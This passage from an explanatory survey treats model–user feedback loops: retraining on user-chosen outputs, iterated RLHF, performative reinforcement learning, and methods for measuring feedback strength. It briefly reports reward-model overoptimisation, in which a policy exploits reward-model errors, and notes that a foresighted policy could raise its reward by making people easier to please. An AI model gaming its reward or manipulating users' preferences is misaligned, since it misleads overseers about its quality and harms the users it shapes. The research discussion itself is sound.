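| 5 | About 1 in 10 billion | 29% |

The theorem's condition is sufficient for convergence but very far from necessary. When τ is 0, users choose at random, and the loop is the mix of human and model-written text described in the previous section. That loop converges whenever there is any fresh text, but the theorem still requires η to be below 1/6. At τ = 5, a developer who trained on 5,000 examples per round could include only one chosen output about every two million rounds under the condition. The proof would work with constants half as large, but that would only double these limits.

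The exact limit still matters. With τ = 5 and η = 0.5, the two-answer loop settles at either 73 or 27 percent "yes", depending on where it starts, even though half of its training data is reference data split evenly between "yes" and "no".

### Experiments with simulated users

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on an image generator, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 images, and a program standing in for the users selected 5,000 of them using the large-K version of the choice rule with τ = 5. The researchers then fine-tuned the generator for 1,000 steps on a mixture of selected and real images. Preferences moved 1 percent of the way toward the generator's output each round.

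When users initially preferred aeroplanes and training used no reference data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent to more than 95 percent. When users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When half of the training data came from the original dataset, aeroplanes levelled off at about 50 percent. At η = 0.1, the shares of all ten classes stayed close to equal, whichever class users preferred at first.

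The stable result at η = 0.1 fits the theory but is weak evidence for a single resting point. If retraining copies the mixture accurately, a 90 percent share of reference data keeps every class between 9 and 19 percent, whatever users choose. The runs were also too short for preferences to settle. Preferences shifted by only 1 percent per round, so they kept about 82 percent of their initial value after 20 rounds, and the simulated users in the two runs still preferred very different images.

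For the same reason, the runs without reference data mostly show what selection does when preferences are nearly fixed. When the researchers raised the adjustment rate to 0.3, lock-in took longer. Preferences quickly moved toward the generator's initial output, which was balanced, and this weakened the selection for aeroplanes until aeroplanes became more common again. A model can therefore weaken a strong preference that users already hold, as well as create a new one.

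Other settings affected the speed as expected. Choosing from ten images was almost as fast as the large-K version, while choosing from two was slower. With τ = 1, the classes were still fairly balanced after 20 rounds. In each of three runs, a second image generator, a diffusion model, produced only 58 to 59 percent aeroplanes after ten rounds. Under the idealized equations, the share would have reached about 94 percent after one round, so actual fine-tuning was much slower than in the theory.

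The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news articles on four topics. In each round, the model generated 5,000 texts and the simulated users chose 2,500 of them. When the users preferred sports and there was no reference data, sports articles made up more than 90 percent of the output after ten rounds. Reference data again reduced the concentration. However, GPT-2 didn't produce equal shares of the four topics even when it trained only on balanced reference data, and the shares fluctuated from round to round.

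### Choosing reference data by cost

Some reference data cost more to collect than others, so Wei and colleagues also ask how a developer can protect rare content at the lowest cost. The developer specifies a minimum share of the output for each protected class and a cost per example. For each value of η, the developer solves a linear program to find the cheapest reference data that keep every protected class at or above its minimum, even if users never choose it. For example, if frogs must make up at least 8 percent of the output, they must make up at least 0.08/(1 − η) of the reference data. The developer then compares the costs across values of η.

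In the image experiment, the researchers protected frogs, horses, ships and trucks, which cost 25 to 30 units per image. Aeroplanes and cars cost 1 unit, and the other classes cost 11 to 16.

| Reference data | η | Cost per round | Lowest share of a protected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all classes | 0.5 | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal shares of all classes | 0.2 | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the linear program | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4% |

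The designed data cost a third less than the equal-share data that also met the target. Almost all of the saving came from not collecting birds, cats, deer and dogs. Even at η = 0.2, the linear program's choice would have cost only 46,378, because the developer needs 400 images of each protected class per round at any value of η. The unprotected classes have no such minimum and could disappear if users stopped choosing them.

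The value η = 0.67 is far above the theorem's limit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a single resting point. The minimum shares still hold after every round if retraining copies the mixture accurately. The method did worse with GPT-2, which copied the mixture poorly. The researchers wanted world news to make up 15 percent of the output and set a higher target in the linear program to compensate for GPT-2's errors. World news still reached only 14 percent, at a higher cost than with equal shares, which gave about 12 percent.

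### Repeated reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers often use people's choices indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model (the policy) to produce answers with high predicted rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far from a reference model. In iterated RLHF, they collect new judgements of the latest policy's answers and repeat both steps.

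Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe this process as performative prediction. The reward model takes the place of θ, and D(θ) gives the answers that the policy produces after training against that reward model. A reward model is performatively stable if fresh judgements of those answers would produce the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues argue that the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues generally doesn't apply, because it requires the map D to be ε-sensitive, and a small change in the reward model can greatly change the policy that maximizes it.

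The penalty determines how large this change is. Let κ be its strength, and suppose it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice. In the two-answer example, the best policy has the stance

m = m_ref + (reward of "yes" − reward of "no")/κ

where m_ref is the reference model's stance. Wolf and colleagues set κ to 0.0001. With an evenly split reference model, moving the difference in rewards from −0.0005 to 0.0005 would then change the best policy from 0.7 to 99.3 percent "yes". Strictly speaking, a finite ε exists here, but it is enormous. Without any penalty, the best policy would jump from all "no" to all "yes", as in the threshold example. In practice, developers stop training before the policy reaches this optimum, which limits the jump.

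The same formula shows how optimization can amplify a weak influence on people's preferences. Suppose a deployed model with stance m leads people to rate "yes" higher than "no" by c × m, and the reward model learns this difference exactly. The next policy has the stance

mₜ₊₁ = m_ref + (c/κ) × mₜ

This is the running example with s = m_ref and b = c/κ. With m_ref = 0.4 and c = 0.05, a penalty of κ = 0.1 gives b = 0.5, and the stance settles at 0.8. Lowering the penalty to κ = 0.04 gives b = 1.25, and the stance diverges, even though people respond to the model in the same way.

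Whether the drift stops also depends on the reference model. If the developer uses the previous policy as the reference in each round, mₜ replaces m_ref, and each round multiplies the stance by 1 + c/κ. This factor is above one for any positive c, so no penalty, however strong, can stop the drift. A fixed reference model has a similar role to the reference data in Wei and colleagues' loop, since both keep pulling the model toward something that users' latest choices can't change.

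Wolf and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion, although they kept preferences fixed. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate a human judge, and a policy with 410 million parameters. In each of four iterations, they collected judgements on 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model, and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The main danger was overoptimization, in which the policy exploits errors in the smaller reward model to score well with it but scores badly with the simulated judge.

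Overoptimization decreased with each iteration, though the gains became small after the third. The best results came from training the reward model on the judgements from all iterations and restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model each time. Policies that continued from the previous iteration's policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Iterated RLHF can therefore improve even when the sensitivity condition fails, but four iterations are too few to show whether it converges.

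### Guarantees for performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) proves that a penalty can restore convergence when a policy changes its environment. A policy is performatively stable if it earns the highest reward in the environment it creates. For a chatbot, the environment would be its users, who may react differently to the same answer after long exposure to the model.

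The theorem describes a policy by its occupancy measure, d, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Rewards may change by at most ε_r per unit change in d, and the probabilities of moving between situations by at most ε_p. The developer maximizes the total reward minus (λ/2) × ‖d‖². If S is the number of situations and g is the discount factor, which sets how much less each later step counts, repeated optimization converges when

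λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p)/(1 − g)⁴

This penalty addresses the problem that Wolf and colleagues describe because it makes the best policy change gradually with the rewards. But the penalty the theorem requires can be so large that the rewards barely affect the policy. For example, with one situation, two actions, g = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, the theorem requires λ to exceed 2,400. If one action has a reward 1 higher than the other, the best policy under that penalty chooses the better action 50.002 percent of the time. A direct calculation for this case shows that any λ above 0.01 is enough, and at 0.02 the policy would choose the better action every time.

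Mandal and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world, where a learner steered an actor and other agents could override its moves. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents responded smoothly to the learner, but not when they responded very sharply. Retraining converged faster with larger penalties.

Farina and Perdomo had shown that, for prediction, a mixture of models can be stable without any assumption about how people respond. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) finds that when the environment can respond in any way, this result carries over to reinforcement learning only for local stability, which means that no small change to the policies in the mixture would improve their average reward.

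A task with ten steps shows the difference between local and global stability. At each step, one action is safe and the other fails 20 percent of the time. The first action is safe in environment A and the second in environment B. A policy that chooses at random survives all ten steps 35 percent of the time. If its deployments are split evenly between the environments, slightly favouring the first action gains as much in A as it loses in B, so no small change helps. But a policy that always takes the first action survives every time in A and 11 percent of the time in B, or 55 percent on average. The random policy is therefore locally but not globally stable. Mandal proves that if the environment always becomes whichever is worse for the deployed policy, no mixture is globally stable.

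Local stability requires many deployments when there are many situations. With a million situations, two actions, g = 0.9 and rewards of up to 1 per step, Mandal's bound needs about 3.5 billion deployments to reduce the possible gain from such changes to 1, out of a maximum total reward of 10. For global stability, he assumes that the probabilities of moving between situations stay within ε_P of a fixed reference. The remaining gap is then at most g × ε_P/(1 − g)³, plus an error that shrinks with more deployments. With g = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, the first term is 9 out of a maximum of 10, so the guarantee rules out very little. Tasks like the ten-step one show that some gap is unavoidable. For learners with limited data, Mandal proves a stronger lower limit on the gap, about 0.01 in this example.

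### Anticipating changes in the reward model

Another approach is to change what the policy optimizes. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that standard training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's answers become training data for the next reward model. The policy may then concentrate on answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. They call this alignment collapse.

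The full gradient of the policy's reward has a second term, which reflects how its answers will change the reward model. Computing this term exactly is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues add an approximate correction to each answer's score:

−(predicted reward − true value) × ‖gradient of the predicted reward‖²

The gradient is taken with respect to the reward model's parameters. If the reward model overrates an answer, accurate human judgements will lower the answer's score in the next round, and the correction applies part of that reduction in advance. It raises the scores of underrated answers in the same way.

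The developer doesn't know the true value, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version that estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed between its last two versions. They tested both versions on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters for 500 rounds, with another language model simulating human preferences. A third model compared the answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. Excluding ties, the version with access to the simulated preferences beat standard training 63 percent of the time. The lookahead version beat it 55 percent of the time, and nearly half of the lookahead version's comparisons were ties. The significance test for this result accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs.

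The theory behind the correction also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which generally isn't true of neural reward models. In the smaller experiments, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's preferences. Those experiments trained the reward model on the 50 most recent examples, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all past judgements. This difference may partly explain why repeated retraining helped in one study and caused collapse in the other.

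Neither study lets the policy change what people prefer. If it did, a policy trained with full foresight could also increase its reward by making people easier to please. A more immediate problem is that the lookahead version can't distinguish a score that rose because the reward model corrected an error from one that rose because users had come to like the model's answers. In the second case, it would treat those answers as underrated and favour them even more, strengthening the feedback.

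## Measuring the strength of the feedback

To predict whether a loop will converge, a developer needs to know how strongly people respond to the model. Hardt shows that the developer could calculate both the feedback strength b and the independent signal s from three successive models if nothing else changed in the meantime. In practice other things do change, and separating their effects from the model's usually takes a deliberate experiment.

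### Estimates from three successive models

When the next stance is s + b × m, each change in the model's stance is b times the previous change. Hardt uses this to recover b from models at stances m₀, m₁ and m₂:

b = (m₂ − m₁)/(m₁ − m₀)

The first three models in the running example have stances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The stance changes by 0.2 and then by 0.1, so b = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Then s = 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the stable stance is 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The developer could then stop retraining and directly deploy a model with a stance of 0.8.

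The method also works when retraining diverges. With b = 1.2, the stances are 0.4, 0.88 and 1.456, and the ratio of the changes is 1.2, so two retrainings are enough to detect the divergence. A developer who uses a penalty δ has to multiply the ratio by 1 + δ to get b. If the model's stance has stopped changing, both changes are zero and the ratio is undefined.

If the model's stance on each topic affects only what people write about that topic, the developer can repeat the calculation for each topic. If its stance on one topic also affects what people write about others, she needs at least two more models than there are topics. For ten topics she would need at least 12 models, which would take five and a half years at two releases a year.

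Sampling error is a bigger obstacle. If each model learned its stance from 1,000 answers, the estimate of b in this example would typically be off by about 0.5, which is as large as b. With 100,000 answers, the typical error would be about 0.05. This error would double if the developer started measuring one model later, because the changes in stance would be half as large. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* gives confidence regions for the stable model that account for sampling error and for the current model's distance from the stable one.

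The formula also assumes that people respond fully before each retraining. If they respond as slowly as in the section on timing, monthly retraining would give an estimate of 0.95 instead of 0.5.

### Changes that the model did not cause

Suppose a news story raises the independent signal s from 0.4 to 0.45 in the second round. On its own, this would raise the share of "yes" by about one percentage point. The third model's stance is then 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and the estimate of b becomes 0.15/0.2 = 0.75. The developer would infer that s is 0.3 and predict a resting point of 1.2, or 77 percent "yes". If s stays at 0.45, the true resting point is 0.9, or 71 percent.

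The table shows the result for several values of s in the second round. The true value of b is 0.5 in every row.

| New value of s | Third stance | Estimated b | Predicted resting point | True resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 (no change) | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | None | 1.0 |

The error in b equals the change in s divided by the first change in the model's stance. A small outside event can therefore make people seem to ignore the model, or make a converging loop seem to drift forever.

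A fourth model helps only if the developer can assume something about the outside change. If s rises once and stays at 0.45, the next stance is 0.825, and the last two changes give the correct b of 0.5. If s instead rises by 0.05 every round, successive estimates of b are 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90, approaching 1. If the developer knew that the rise was constant, she could solve for both the rise and b with four models, but she would have to learn that from another source.

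More records from the same model don't solve the problem either. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) examines settings where a prediction changes the outcome for the person it concerns. In these settings, past data from one predictor can show at most whether outcomes differ between its predictions, not whether the predictions caused the difference. If a chatbot has always answered a question the same way, its logs contain no evidence of what people would have written after a different answer.

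### Experiments that vary the model

Outside changes cancel out if a developer deploys two versions of the model at the same time to randomly chosen groups. Suppose s is 0.45 and the versions have stances of 0.6 and 0.8. The groups then produce data with stances of 0.75 and 0.85. Dividing the 0.1 difference between the groups by the 0.2 difference between the versions gives b = 0.5, whatever the value of s.

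Such an experiment needs either a large sample or a large difference between the versions. To estimate b with a typical error of 0.05, the developer would need about 94,000 independent answers from each group. With versions at 0.2 and 1.2, she would need only about 3,800 from each group, but the model's answers would be more strongly slanted. If people in the two groups read each other's posts, the groups will become more alike and the estimate of b will be too low.

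In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2025) propose a checkerboard detector, which replaces some or all of a deployed model's predictions with an artificial pattern. The detector divides the range of a feature into blocks and predicts "yes" and "no" in alternate blocks. After a set number of cases (1,000 by default), it swaps the two predictions. If predictions are self-fulfilling, cases of a given class should become more common in a block while the detector predicts that class there. A statistical test then compares the periods of correct and incorrect predictions. Most outside changes don't follow the timetable of the swaps, so they shouldn't trigger the test.

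In simulations, the detector worked well despite sudden outside changes, unless they happened more often than the swaps. Ordinary drift detectors could not distinguish outside changes from those caused by the predictions. When the predictions had no effect, the detector's false alarm rate was between 0 and 20 percent. Gower-Winter and colleagues call these results promising, but 20 percent is far above the 1 percent significance level they chose. A false alarm is also likely if a cluster of cases happens to move from one block to another before a swap.

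The detector performed worse when a deployed model made some of the predictions and had already brought the data close to a stable state. Like the three-model method, it works best before the loop settles. It failed on a credit card dataset in which only 0.17 percent of cases belonged to the smaller class, which suggests that it would also miss effects on rare opinions. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback, so they added simulated feedback to existing ones.

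The detector shows whether feedback exists but doesn't estimate b. It also requires deliberately wrong predictions. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent would be reversing its stance on car-free centres every few weeks for some users, which many developers would consider unacceptable.

### Changing people and learning about them

An experiment with a larger slant gives a better estimate of b, but it also changes the people the developer is trying to learn about. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. They bound how much worse a model could do on the wider population than on its sample, and the bound becomes looser as a larger share of the sample reacts to the model.

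Records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate the limits. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 percent. With 95 percent confidence, the model's loss on the wider population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.30. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this and people's reactions for 0.29. A model that always predicts 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, so a limit of 0.30 is loose even though only 3 percent of people changed.

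These records describe real people, but Rodemann and colleagues had no record of a job centre's predictions, so they fitted their own model and treated the changes as reactions to it. In a second analysis, they simulated job training that always led to a job, and the limit became looser as the share of people who received the training rose from 1 to 50 percent. A looser limit is a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't prove that the model's actual error grows.

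The changed samples are still useful for estimating how many people in the population will react. Suppose that 50, 30 and 40 people in a sample of 1,000 change after three successive releases. Using only the largest number, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that at most 6.1 percent of the population will react. Pooling all three lowers the limit to 4.6 percent. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the initial model, trained before anyone reacted, and using the later samples only to estimate the reaction. This works only if the sample and the population react at the same rate. It also counts only how many people change, while b depends on how much they change.

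### Diversity in conversations with GPT models

The most direct evidence from chatbot users concerns the diversity of what they write about. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that people and language models can reinforce each other's beliefs until a population settles on a false one, and supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

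In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one language model try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person takes repeated noisy measurements and combines them with the language model's stated belief, to which they give a weight of λ₂. The language model combines everyone's stated beliefs and gives each a weight of λ₁. Nobody allows for the fact that the language model's belief already includes their own, so everyone counts the same evidence repeatedly. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the true value if

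(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and that it does reach the true value otherwise. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Above the threshold, confidence from repeated evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a constant amount per round. Even unlimited further evidence then fails to correct the error.

The weights probably depend on the size of the group, so the threshold may be harder to cross than it looks. If the language model averaged people's beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people would have to trust the language model more than themselves.

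Qiu and colleagues ran the simulation with language models instead of people. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, different opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy read all the opinions and broadcast a summary, and the 100 copies updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The researchers didn't retrain any model during the simulation, and the drift toward extremes may partly reflect how GPT-4.1 Nano summarizes and follows instructions.

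The third part does involve real people. It uses WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a website over a year. Qiu and colleagues used language models to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in users' messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They applied it mainly to concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

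If new model versions reinforce existing ideas, the trend in diversity should bend downward when the website switches to one. The main measure showed a significant downward bend at all three switches the researchers could test. But for the later of two GPT-3.5 Turbo updates, only two of the six measures they tried showed a significant decline. Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

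Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 percent of users, adjusting for differences such as language and conversation length. Version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main measure (p = 0.07).

Several other explanations for the drops are possible. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, or something else may have changed around the same time as an update. A new version's abilities could also lead users to ask different questions, even if its training data contained nothing that earlier versions had influenced. The data also have a four-month gap for GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

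Diversity of concepts also differs from diversity of opinion. The measure would be low if everyone asked about car-free centres, even if they disagreed completely about them. The study therefore gives some evidence that updates change what people write to chatbots, but it gives no estimate of b.

### Experiments with simulated changes in use

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) retrained language models but simulated the people who use them. The models were Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each generation, a model responded to prompts from two groups, and the researchers trained the next model on its responses. They assumed that a group the model serves badly will use it less and so contribute less data.

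The tasks were to continue news articles, write creative or factual text, and solve easy or hard maths problems. To represent human feedback, the researchers reduced one group's share of the prompts by a fixed amount per generation. In the news task, for example, left-leaning articles fell from 40 to 22 percent of the prompts over three generations. The researchers set this schedule in advance, so it didn't depend on how well the model had served either group.

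The original Llama 3.1 8B model wrote right-leaning continuations 55.9 percent of the time on balanced test articles. The table shows the figure after three more generations with the same schedule.

| Training text | Each model continues from the last | Each model restarts from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Real articles | 59.8% | 60.9% |
| Model-written articles | 71.4% | 64.9% |

Training on model-written text increased the bias, especially when each model inherited its predecessor's weights. Wang and colleagues also report that the simulated feedback sped up this increase, but one comparison using Llama 2 suggests that the new prompts caused the difference, not the shrinking left-leaning share. Bias rose from 58.0 to 70.6 percent when the researchers reused the same prompts, to 74.0 percent with new prompts and a shrinking share, and to 74.6 percent with new prompts and a constant share.

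Bias also depended on the training method. It fell slightly, from 63.1 to 61.3 percent, in a preliminary test that trained each model to prefer the better written of two responses. Keeping data from earlier generations slowed the increase in bias in most of the other tests.

In maths, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems narrowed over the generations, but mostly because the models became worse overall. The simulated shift toward easy problems slowed both the narrowing and the decline in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while a 7-billion-parameter model deteriorated faster. A smaller gap between groups therefore does not necessarily mean that a loop has become fairer.

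### The missing measurement for deployed models

No one appears to have published a measurement of ε or b for a deployed language model. Qiu and colleagues observed real users but didn't measure how far the models themselves had moved. Wang and colleagues chose the feedback themselves because they had no access to commercial systems' data on user preferences. Experiments such as the essay study by Abdulhai and colleagues measure a chatbot's effect on individual writers in one session, which is only part of b.

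Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized experiments, which chatbot developers are best placed to run. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some volunteers. To estimate b, they would also have to collect what the volunteers write elsewhere, since a later web crawl would find that writing. The experiment would have to run long enough for opinions to change.

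Even a good experiment would measure the response only near the models it tested. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* estimates sensitivity at the deployed models and treats the bound for all models as a separate problem. If the response is 2·tanh(m), for example, testing versions at stances of 2 and 2.5 would give an estimated feedback strength of 0.09, although the strength is about 2 near an even split. Experiments can therefore show that feedback is strong at a particular stance, but they can't show that it is weak everywhere without an assumption about undeployed models.
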